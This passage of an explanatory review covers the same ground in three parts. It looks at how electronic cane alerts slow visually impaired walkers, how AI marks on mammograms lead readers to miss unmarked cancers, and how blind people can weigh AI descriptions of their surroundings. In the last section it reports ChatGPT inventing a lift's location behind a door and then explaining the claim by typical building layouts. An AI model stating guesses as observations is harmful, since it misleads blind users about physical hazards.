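| Blindfolded, ordinary cane | 0.33 | 1.4 | 2.9 | – | – |
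| Blindfolded, conical view | 0.28 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 21.7 |
| Blindfolded, tunnel view | 0.31 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Visually impaired, ordinary cane | 0.54 | 1.2 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Visually impaired, conical view | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Visually impaired, tunnel view | 0.50 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

In both groups, people walked more slowly on walks with more alerts, which supports the first explanation. The results also support the second. The conical view produced two to three times as many vibrations as the tunnel view, but the extra vibrations did not reduce collisions. Walkers had usually received an alert about the box they then hit. Among the blindfolded students, 70 per cent of collisions were with a box the cane had just touched. They knew the box was there and still failed to get round it, so earlier or more frequent alerts would not have solved the problem.

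The results are evidence against deliberate braking, at least on a course this crowded. When an alert slowed the students, it did so for only 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, over 25 to 40 centimetres, before they sped up again. They were still well short of the box, since vibrations came on average 2.2 metres before it. The visually impaired walkers showed the same brief slowdown.

It remains unclear whether complexity matters. A vibration from the three-motor, four-metre version slowed people no more than one from the simple two-metre version. People may have decoded the distances easily, but Skovfoged and colleagues think they may have ignored the distances and noticed only that something was there. The visually impaired participants found four metres too long. One of them compared the vibrations to "the boy who cried wolf", because they couldn't tell which ones were relevant.

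### The price of one alert

Skovfoged and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor adds to or takes away from walking speed. For the visually impaired group, leaving out a negligible term for collisions, it comes to:

speed = 0.59 − 0.025 × (boxes touched with the cane) − 0.012 × (boxes signalled by vibration)

On a typical walk with the conical view, the user's cane touched 2.5 boxes and vibrations signalled 2.4. The touches reduced walking speed by 0.063 metres per second and the vibrations by 0.029, to 0.50. Without the vibrations, the speed would be 0.53. Over seven metres, the vibrations add about three quarters of a second, or a third of a second for each box signalled. Touching a box slowed the user about twice as much as a vibration did, but the cane, unlike a vibration, may physically stop the user.

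At the observed speeds of 0.54 and 0.50 metres per second, walking 100 metres takes 185 seconds with the ordinary cane and 200 with the augmented one. Because the published speeds are rounded, the true gap could be between 11 and 19 seconds.

The model is less accurate for the tunnel view. With 2.2 boxes touched and 1.2 signalled, it predicts 0.52 metres per second, but people walked at 0.50. Each tunnel vibration seems to have slowed people more than a conical one did. A vibration that always means "in your path" may warrant a stronger reaction. Participants also found it awkward to keep track of where both their chest and the cane were pointing. Fewer alerts therefore won't necessarily slow people less if each one takes more thought.

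The slowdown per alert is also less certain than the formula suggests. People who walk slowly spend longer on the course and sweep the cane more often, so slow walking can itself produce more alerts. Counting each box only once reduces this problem but does not remove it. When the visually impaired walkers were moving at 0.52 metres per second or faster, they slowed down after three quarters of the vibrations. The vibrations may not have caused this, because anyone who is moving fast at one moment on a crowded course is likely to be slower two seconds later. The better evidence is that the same six people were slower overall with the augmented cane, though six is a small group.

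Participants also had only five to ten minutes of practice. In tests with a few days' training, people have typically walked faster, so some of the hindrance may fade. The vibrations also reached the same hand that was feeling the cane, which may have made them harder to interpret. However, the laboratory had no traffic to listen to, and alerts might hinder people more on a street.

### Obstacles at head height

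Skovfoged and colleagues conclude that the only good reason to use current augmented canes is to avoid obstacles above the ground. Their experiment included no such obstacles, so it did not test the canes in the situation where they have the most to offer.

A delay of 15 seconds per 100 metres adds up to two and a half minutes per kilometre. Losing a few minutes a day may be acceptable to someone who hits their head every month, as some of Manduchi and Kurniawan's respondents did. A person who travels mainly on clear, familiar pavements may reasonably decide that the extra alerts aren't worth the delay.

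Using cardboard boxes as obstacles probably made the trade-off between fewer collisions and slower walking look worse than it is. Walking into an empty box hardly delays an experienced cane user, and collisions had no measurable effect on the speed of the visually impaired group. Walking into a lamp post would cause a much longer delay, as well as injury, so a device that prevented it could partly make up for the delays it causes.

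Extra alerts should also do less harm if the device gives them only for obstacles the cane cannot find. Low branches are rare compared with bins, walls and parked bicycles, so a device that ignored everything below the waist would be silent most of the time. Pointing the sensor upwards is not enough to achieve this. The Brazilian electronic cane was meant for obstacles above the waist but still reacted to more than a quarter of those on the ground. It also missed about a third of the hanging obstacles when visually impaired people used it, so they could not assume the path was clear when it gave no alert.

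### Blindfolded volunteers as substitutes

Blindfolded sighted people are easier to recruit than blind cane users, but testing them makes an ordinary cane look worse than it is. In a part of the Brazilian experiment without obstacles, the blindfolded group walked at 0.60 metres per second without a cane and 0.47 with one. The cane slowed them because they were still learning to hold and sweep it. *Multimodal Navigation and Virtual Companion System* reports a similar result for sighted people following a navigation device, who took about eight minutes to walk a route with a cane and seven without. According to the paper, this does not apply to people with visual impairments.

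Blindfolded groups may still be useful for measuring relative differences, since both groups in the Brazilian experiment slowed by about the same proportion. The two groups in the experiment by Skovfoged and colleagues also agreed on most points, but the tunnel view slowed the visually impaired participants and did not significantly slow the blindfolded students. A developer who had tested only the students could have concluded that filtering alerts to the path ahead solved the problem. The groups probably differed because the students had to think about everything they did with the cane, while the experienced users noticed the one new thing they had to think about.

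Researchers still often leave blind people out of their tests. Of the 22 complete systems that Zandi and colleagues compare, only five were reportedly tested with people confirmed to be blind or to have low vision, and 21 of the 82 participants in those tests were blindfolded. Head-height hazards give researchers a particular reason to avoid blind participants, because they don't want to injure them. In *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026), six blindfolded sighted people tested a robot guide dog that also detects things the dog could walk under, such as a bent branch and a lamp. The experiment compared it with an ordinary robot dog and with feeling one's way unassisted, but not with a cane. Soft obstacles that swing or come loose are a better solution, because they let cane users take part without much risk.

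### Choosing which obstacles deserve an alert

A device filters by relevance when it detects many objects but alerts the user only to those that matter at the moment. The simplest rule is to alert the user to anything closer than, say, two metres. With this rule, the device gives an alert for a lamp post that the user will pass safely, but not for a cyclist six metres away who is heading straight for them. A rule based on time to contact also takes movement into account. The device extends the paths of the user and the object in straight lines and gives an alert if the two would come too close too soon. If the cyclist six metres away is closing at three metres per second, contact is two seconds away.

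Straight lines are only a guess, especially when the measurements are noisy. A third method therefore treats each future position as a cloud of possibilities that spreads out with time. For every moment in the next few seconds, it works out how much the user's cloud overlaps with the object's. It then adds these values up:

risk = sum over future moments of (chance of collision at that moment × chance that nothing has ended the danger before then)

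The second factor gives less weight to distant moments, because the user or the object may have turned away by then.

*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (Tourki, Prevel and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on recordings from NOA, a camera vest that warns its wearer through bone-conduction headphones. The researchers first asked visually impaired users and mobility trainers what makes a good warning. Preferences varied a lot. Some people wanted continuous sound while they followed a wall, and others wanted only a first alert. As a compromise, the researchers decided that a warning should begin three seconds before an object comes within a metre of the user and stop once the object is more than two metres away.

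By this standard, only about 2 per cent of the objects in the real scenes needed a warning. The scenes had an average of 7.4 objects in view, so there was roughly one relevant object for every seven scenes. A device that reported everything it detected would give nearly all its warnings unnecessarily, even if it identified every object correctly.

The collision-risk method scored 67 per cent, and the other two scored 51. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct, false and missed warnings, counted frame by frame. A device that should warn in 100 frames, does so in 80 of them and also gives 20 false warnings scores 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Before the researchers steadied the noisy tracking of objects, the collision-risk method scored 21 per cent, worse than the simple distance rule at 28. A sophisticated filter is therefore of little use if the device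 cannot track objects reliably. The test used recorded data, so it does not show whether anyone would walk better with the improved warnings.

The three-second standard also doesn't account for the cane, so a box on the pavement counts as relevant even though the user will probably find it with the cane a moment later. Skovfoged and colleagues recommend leaving out stationary objects that are outside the straight path or more than two metres away, and letting users ask for more. One participant did not want information about the sides when walking along a pavement but would have liked it when searching for something. No fixed rule can suit both situations, so users need a quick way to switch.

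Some evidence suggests that filtering can work. Skovfoged and colleagues mention two earlier aids that helped visually impaired people walk faster than they did with a cane alone. Both aids reported only what was in the path ahead, and both had sensors on the head or body rather than the cane. That placement may have spared users from having to relate two directions to each other. Both also gave alerts as sound, which could mask traffic noise outside a laboratory.

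### Recent AI devices against the cane

Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues (2026) also tested NOA, with 13 blind and low-vision people, in *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired*. Participants walked a 28-metre corridor with a white cane alone, with the cane and NOA, and with the cane and the BuzzClip, a small ultrasonic device that vibrates. The order varied between participants. NOA used fixed rules to select likely collisions. Two of the four obstacles were cardboard boxes on the floor, and the others were foam rolls hanging at waist and head height.

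People bumped into obstacles with their bodies 2.9 times on average with the cane alone, 1.6 times with NOA and 3.5 times with the BuzzClip. They walked at 68 per cent of their preferred speed with the cane, 60 per cent with NOA and 57 per cent with the BuzzClip. Both devices slowed them, but only NOA reduced these collisions. NOA's filter may not explain its advantage over the BuzzClip, because NOA also indicated an obstacle's direction and height, which the BuzzClip did not. Turning NOA's filter off for half the walks would have been a better test of filtering.

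Pittet and colleagues found no significant increase in perceived workload with NOA, but the average rating for mental demand rose from 3.6 to 7.5 out of 20, and a group of 13 could easily be too small to confirm a real increase. They suggest that people slowed down mainly because they were unfamiliar with the device. Participants had read the manuals for about an hour and trained for about 45 minutes. Twelve of the 13 said they would choose NOA over the BuzzClip or using neither device. The company that makes NOA employed at least one of the researchers.

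*Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 blind students aged 10 to 20 at two Indian schools, on longer and more natural routes. The students used their own canes, with and without glasses that describe obstacles and their distance by voice. With the glasses, collisions fell from 4.3 to 2.0 on a 100-metre indoor route and from 1.6 to 0.6 on a 410-metre outdoor one. Pauses of more than five seconds also became rarer, but the students took longer on both routes, so they must have walked more slowly between pauses.

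The drop in collisions calls for some caution. The researchers counted contact by the cane as well as by the body, and a cane works by touching things. They also recorded whether each walk included any obstacle collision. Outdoors, more walks did when people wore the glasses, and the researchers do not explain why. One of the researchers worked for a technology company connected with the glasses.

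Converting the results to the time needed for 100 metres makes the delays easier to compare. The NOA figures are approximate because they rely on the group's average preferred speed.

| Test with visually impaired people | Ordinary cane | With device | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian electronic cane (2020) | 250 s | 303 s | 53 s |
| Skovfoged and colleagues, either view | 185 s | 200 s | 15 s |
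| Pittet and colleagues, NOA | 150 s | 170 s | 20 s |
| Gogate and colleagues, indoors | 229 s | 255 s | 26 s |
| Gogate and colleagues, outdoors | 141 s | 153 s | 12 s |

The smallest delay was on the outdoor route, which was also the most realistic. The courses and devices differ too much to say why, but obstacles outdoors may have been further apart, so that the glasses gave fewer alerts.

In *Perception and satisfaction of blind individuals regarding an electronic cane prototype*, Texeira, Costa and colleagues found no significant difference in walking time or collisions between ten blind people's own canes and a prototype that vibrated on the wrist for obstacles within a metre. All ten preferred their own canes, and half gave their lack of experience with the prototype as a reason. Each person walked only once with each cane, always using their own first, so the study could have missed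 a modest slowdown.

*Implementing blind navigation through multi-modal sensing and gait guidance* (2025) reports a larger exception. People walked about 23 per cent faster indoors with its device than with a white cane, and took about 32 per cent less time outdoors. The device guides the user's walking as well as sensing obstacles, which is closer to what a guide dog does. This may matter a great deal, because someone given a direction to follow has less to work out than someone who gets an alert and must find their own way around the obstacle.

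*An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (Akarma, Ahmad and Syed, 2026) describes an AI cane that alerts users only when something potentially relevant changes. Users avoided a raised hazard in 26 of 30 trials. The usability test involved 12 blindfolded people, and no trial tested the same people with an ordinary cane. The cane takes about a third of a second to recognise an object, and a person walks roughly 40 centimetres in that time. This uses up part of the extra warning distance before the user feels or hears an alert.

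## Computer marks that narrow a visual search

Computer marks on a medical image can interfere with a practised skill, even when they are quick to check, by changing where people look and when they stop looking. The mark is usually a box or circle, and newer detection software may add a score for how suspicious the marked area is.

### Why unmarked areas get less attention

A bright box on a grey mammogram catches the eye even when the reader knows it may be wrong. After checking it, the reader has to decide how much longer to search. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people can seldom check a complex scene item by item and have no clear memory of where they have already looked. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people often look at the same items repeatedly before they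 find a simple target. A reader who has checked every mark can therefore feel that they have covered the whole image, and may not remember their search well enough to notice that they haven't.

If the software marks most cancers, it makes sense for the reader to search unmarked areas a little less, because they are less likely to contain one. But a reader who does this may miss the same cancers the software missed.

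### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate, H, is the share of images with a target in which the reader reports one. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of images without a target in which the reader reports one. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" and 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

Readers can raise their hit rate just by reporting cancer more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. Psychologists therefore measure how well a person tells the two kinds of image apart. They call this sensitivity too, and write it as d′ ("d-prime"):

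d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2. Someone who reports cancer equally often whether or not it is there has a d′ of zero.

The table uses invented numbers. There are 400 cancers, and the software marks 300 of them.

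| Cancers | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 that the software marks | 240 (80%) | 276 (92%) |
| 100 that it does not mark | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |
| All 400 | 320 (80%) | 341 (85%) |

The reader finds 21 more cancers in total but 15 fewer of the unmarked ones. A trial that reported only the total would correctly show a benefit but would not reveal the loss. With the same percentages, a reader using software that marked fewer than about 56 per cent of cancers would find fewer in total than without it.

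Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent without marks, which gives a d′ of 2.12. If the rate stays at 10 per cent with marks, d′ rises to 2.33. If the rate rises to 15 per cent, d′ falls to 2.08, even though the reader finds more cancers.

The example also assumes that marked and unmarked cancers are equally easy to see. The software may well miss the same cancers that people find hard to see, so a low detection rate for unmarked cancers does not prove that the marks did harm. A fair test would compare how often people find the same cancers with the software on and off.

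### Lessons from the older software

By 2010, American radiologists were reading about three quarters of mammograms with detection software. The software seems to have done little good. Yeager describes a 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms in which the software increased false alarms without improving the detection of cancer.

Good programs of that generation found about 90 per cent of cancers but also averaged one false mark for every two images. A thousand screening images with five cancers would have about 500 false marks and at most five true ones. Readers had good reason to distrust the marks. Nishikawa and colleagues found in 2012 that radiologists acted on only 30 per cent of the correct ones.

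In the same year, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested whether marks could also make the search itself worse. They tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training who searched noisy images for a target. Some searched without help, and others had simulated software that marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distractors, harmless items that people might mistake for a target.

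In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. People missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets without the software. Drew says in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that this loss roughly cancelled the gain on marked targets. In the second experiment, the marks mainly helped people judge whether an item was a target. These marks brought no clear benefit, but people did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

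People shown the computer's marks looked at less of the image in both experiments. This may therefore do harm mainly when a target is hard to find, and little when it is hard to recognise.

### Rare cancers and missing marks

Fewer than one in a hundred screening mammograms shows a cancer, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

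Kunar and colleagues trained people from outside medicine to look for cancers placed in real mammograms. A mark in the right place reduced misses. When the mark was misplaced or absent, people missed a large proportion of the cancers. In later experiments, participants looked for several kinds of mass, some of them harmless. Wrong marks then also led to more false alarms, and people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside a mark. Under Kunar and colleagues' over-reliance hypothesis, people come to depend on the marks and so fail to detect a visible cancer that the software has not marked.

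In an experiment published in 2024, people relied too much on a message beside the mammogram that warned of a possible cancer without showing where it was. The software's verdict can evidently influence readers without directing their gaze, so a box that draws the eye cannot fully explain their over-reliance.

### Tracking radiologists' eyes with modern AI

Newer AI produces far fewer false marks than the older software, according to a radiologist quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but it still misses some invasive cancers. Because readers have more reason to trust the newer AI, they may be more reassured when it leaves an area unmarked.

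In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of the breast the reader looked at closely | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
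| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The d′ calculated from the two rates rises from about 2.1 to 2.5. Chance could account for the change in either rate, but a measure of accuracy that combines results at many levels of suspicion improved clearly. The readers also looked closely at about a seventh less of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it was for these mammograms as a whole, but an average can't show whether readers did worse on the cancers that the AI missed. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured readers and helped them get through normal cases faster. Readers would presumably go through a mammogram just as quickly if it showed a cancer that the AI had scored low.

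Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) looked at such cancers directly in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

The median hit rate for the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent. A typical reader found about ten of them alone, but only five or six with the AI. Their eye movements changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second. In an interview-style summary of the work, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers put less effort into the search. But a 6 per cent drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly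 half the hits. Readers may often have looked at the cancer and taken it for normal tissue because the AI had not flagged it.

Wrong marks did not do the same damage. Of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged, readers cleared 21 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, which six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the AI and two with it. The AI's scores for it were 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low numbers may have reassured readers despite the AI's marks.

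The test was designed so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If it missed one in ten in a clinic, the same 32-point fall in the readers' hit rate on those missed cancers would lower their overall hit rate by 3.2 points, and a gain of about 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset it. The readers also had little experience working with AI, and with practice they might learn where it fails.

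Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to set their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. The easiest way to do this is to mark more places, but readers took longer over mammograms with more marks, spending 25 seconds on one with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

Endoscopists search a moving picture, so time spent on one spot may mean missing another. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* examines how their gaze relates to finding adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a test of computer marks on a similar task. Forty-two readers watched videos that moved through a bowel reconstructed from CT scans. They identified 87 per cent of the polyps with marks and 74 per cent without. With marks, their eyes also reached the polyps about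 a tenth of a second sooner. Marks held the attention of inexperienced readers for longer, which could cause them to miss a second polyp before it left the screen. Each video contained only one polyp, so the experiment could not test this.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

An AI can also suggest a verdict on the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

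In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless features. The table shows how wrong advice affected readers in each experiment.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated clear, no AI | Harmless scans rated clear, false AI mark |
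|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare reading with correct advice to reading with wrong advice, not to unaided reading, so part of each drop could come from losing useful help. The aneurysm figures do compare reading with the AI to unaided reading, but each is based on only 30 ratings.

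Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected the most experienced readers only against false marks on brain scans. This may be because experts can inspect a falsely marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but have no particular spot to inspect when a mark is missing. That could also explain why the experienced readers tested by Taib and colleagues coped with false marks but missed so many unmarked cancers.

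In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but 7 per cent of the time they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Experts with more experience or more faith in their own ability relied on the AI less.

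### When AI-assisted readers find more disease

These experiments contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so trials in ordinary screening better show the overall effect. The largest body of evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives and cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

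The trial of 105,915 women also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, so the rate should rise if AI causes readers to overlook a lot of disease. But Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the rate of invasive interval cancers was 16 per cent lower with AI. However, the AI also sorted the mammograms by risk, so the benefit did not come from the marks alone.

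AI may help less specialised readers most. In a study of DeepHealth's software, general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to the rate of breast specialists, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). Axente is the company's communications director.

Some comparisons do not favour AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a test with an unusually large share of cancers, in which AI lowered the hit rate by 7 per cent and raised specificity by 28 per cent. The average time two readers spent on an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. Readers who save time on normal images may detect fewer cancers.

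Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In a Stockholm trial of about 55,000 women, an AI worked as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that doctors called back 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged by only one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. A hospital that warned its radiologists only about over-reliance might make this distrust worse.

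Results for colonoscopy depend on the setting. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a combined analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 20 per cent and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55 per cent. Most of the extra finds were tiny, and AI did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and hard to see. Doctors using AI also removed 39 per cent more polyps of a usually harmless kind. But the eye-movement study of endoscopists cites a more recent analysis that included results from everyday practice and found no improvement in adenoma detection. The endoscopist's technique may explain part of this difference, since the software can only mark what the camera shows.

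### Showing marks after a first look

Radiologists could avoid some of these problems by searching the image before they see any marks. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection against being swayed by someone else's answer.

An experiment at the University of Warwick, published in 2022, tested the idea with students who had no medical training. In each condition, they searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software marked 60 of those cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and left the other 20 unmarked.

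In one session, some participants saw the marks from the start. In another, they could ask for the marks after giving a first answer, and they did so for only 34 per cent of the images. With optional marks, they missed more of the cancers (32 per cent, compared with 26 per cent with automatic marks) but had fewer false alarms (17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent).

A second group gave a first answer and then always saw the marks. They missed 21 per cent of the cancers this way, compared with 29 per cent when they saw the marks from the start, without significantly more false alarms. Nearly all the improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place. For cancers with no mark, the order made no clear difference. When people answered first, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11 per cent instead of 6, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

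Even the improvement on wrongly marked images is doubtful. Participants reported only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so someone who believed a misplaced mark would have scored a hit without seeing the cancer. In a clinic, that answer might still lead to further tests that find it.

People may also search less carefully the first time if they know that marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) found in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* that non-experts covered less of the image when they searched it before seeing marks than when they searched without the software. Radiologists may behave differently, but a hospital that has them search before seeing the marks should check that this first search remains thorough.

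Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations. Researchers had secretly changed 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. According to *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, the altered advice swayed the radiologists about as often when it came before their own decision (36.1 per cent of cases) as when it came afterwards and they could revise that decision (33.9 per cent).

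### Graded marks and warnings

An ordinary mark appears only when the software's suspicion score for a spot passes a threshold, so a spot just below the threshold looks the same to the reader as one scored as completely normal. A graded mark shows how high the score is, for example by using a stronger colour for a more suspicious spot. A borderline spot that would otherwise have no mark then gets a faint one.

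In an artificial colour-search task, people distinguished targets from distractors better with graded rings around every item than with all-or-nothing rings around the suspicious ones. They took no longer to answer, and the advantage was similar for rare and common targets. However, each display had only six items, and a mammogram with a coloured ring around every possible spot would be much harder to read.

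Opinions are mixed on heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI. In the Milan experiment, heat maps roughly halved the share of cases in which altered advice swayed the readers, to about 17 per cent. But Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the AI found something, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Warnings have limited effects. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning about the software hardly changed how people searched. When a mark was wrong, telling people outright not to use the marks reduced both misses and false alarms, but with rarer cancers it reduced only false alarms. People still made more errors with wrong marks in every experiment. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* varied how accurate the software was and whether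 people knew its accuracy, and found that knowing it led to worse decisions.

An AI could instead indicate how reliable it is on each image, so that readers know when to search harder. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system, presented at a radiology conference, with a hit rate of 93 per cent. Researchers would still need to give readers the same AI-missed cancers with and without the reliability information, because the hit rate does not show whether readers make fewer errors when the AI is wrong. The hardest cases would be cancers that the AI misses while rating its own reading as reliable.

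## Trusting or checking an AI's description of the surroundings

While a radiologist who doubts a computer's mark can look at the same spot again, a blind person who doubts a spoken description of a street can only compare it with what they hear, feel and remember. This comparison works well for some information and not at all for the rest.

### From camera to speech

Most camera assistants now use a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images as well as words and answers in text. One part of the model converts a photo or video frames into numbers that represent their contents. Another part writes an answer piece by piece, using those numbers, the user's question and patterns from its training data. A speech program then reads the answer aloud.

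AI descriptions of the surroundings take time to produce. *Navig-AI-tion* (2026) reports an average delay of 3.3 seconds with an older Google model optimised for speed over quality. A pedestrian walks about 4.5 metres in that time, so a description of anything closer than five metres may be out of date when it arrives. *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark of videos from blind people, measured 4.6 and 15.5 seconds per response for two open models processing 32 frames. Systems that split the work can be much quicker. In a walking test, *ForeSightGuide* (2026) updated its fast alerts every 650 milliseconds on average and left fuller instructions to a vision-language model.

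Assistants also leave things out, partly to keep their messages short. *InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app for walking in unfamiliar places. Its offline mode uses an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of object. Every three seconds, the app announces only the nearest object on the user's priority list, with its distance from a depth sensor and its clock direction, as in "bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock". By default the list contains people, five kinds of vehicle and traffic lights. It does not include e-scooters, although the researchers had watched a blind man walk into one that his cane had missed. In online mode users can add any object, but the server returns results for only about one frame every three seconds.

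A vision-language model may also invent an answer that the picture doesn't contain, based on what is typical of such a scene. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind woman who was facing a wooden door and looking for a lift. ChatGPT answered that the lift should be behind the door. When she questioned this, it attributed the answer to typical building layouts.

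### What current services and glasses do

With Be My AI, the user takes a photo, hears a description and can ask questions about it. Microsoft's Seeing AI also reads text and identifies products and colours. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, accept live video, so the user can move the camera and talk at the same time. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these live services are general-purpose products, not designed for people who take in a scene by ear, one item after another. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera in the frame and answer spoken questions about the view.

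In *AIDEN* (2025), Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues tried out Seeing AI, Be My Eyes, Envision and the Meta glasses. They found that these products guide people mainly by sound and offer limited real-time help with reaching an object.

The makers' messages about using AI to get around are hard to reconcile. *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (2026) recounts how Be My Eyes and OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o as a live outdoor assistant for a blind person in a city. But when Chang and colleagues opened ChatGPT's live video, an on-screen warning advised against using it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect health or safety. The warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it out, so blind users were the least likely to find out about it.

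### How much weight a description deserves

Suppose a blind person in a corridor judges from echoes and memory that a door is 4 metres away, and the assistant puts it at 6 metres. If neither estimate tends to be too long or too short, and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The variance is the square of s, the estimate's standard deviation, which is roughly its typical error. The AI's weight is

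w = (1/s_AI²) / (1/s_AI² + 1/s_user²)

and the user's own estimate gets the rest, 1 − w.

If the AI's typical error is 2 metres and the user's is 1 metre, the AI's weight, w, is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. If the AI estimates 6 metres and the user estimates 4, the combined estimate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 metres. Its typical error is the square root of w² × s_AI² + (1 − w)² × s_user², or 0.89 metres. The AI is much less accurate than the user, but it still improves the estimate a little if the user gives it a small enough weight.

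| Weight given to the AI | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring it) | 4.0 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.2 (best) | 4.4 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.4 | 4.8 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.8 | 5.6 m | 1.61 m |
| 1 (believing it completely) | 6.0 m | 2.00 m |

A user who gives the AI's estimate a weight above 0.4 would do better to ignore it. In general, an estimate does more harm than good when someone gives it more than twice its correct weight.

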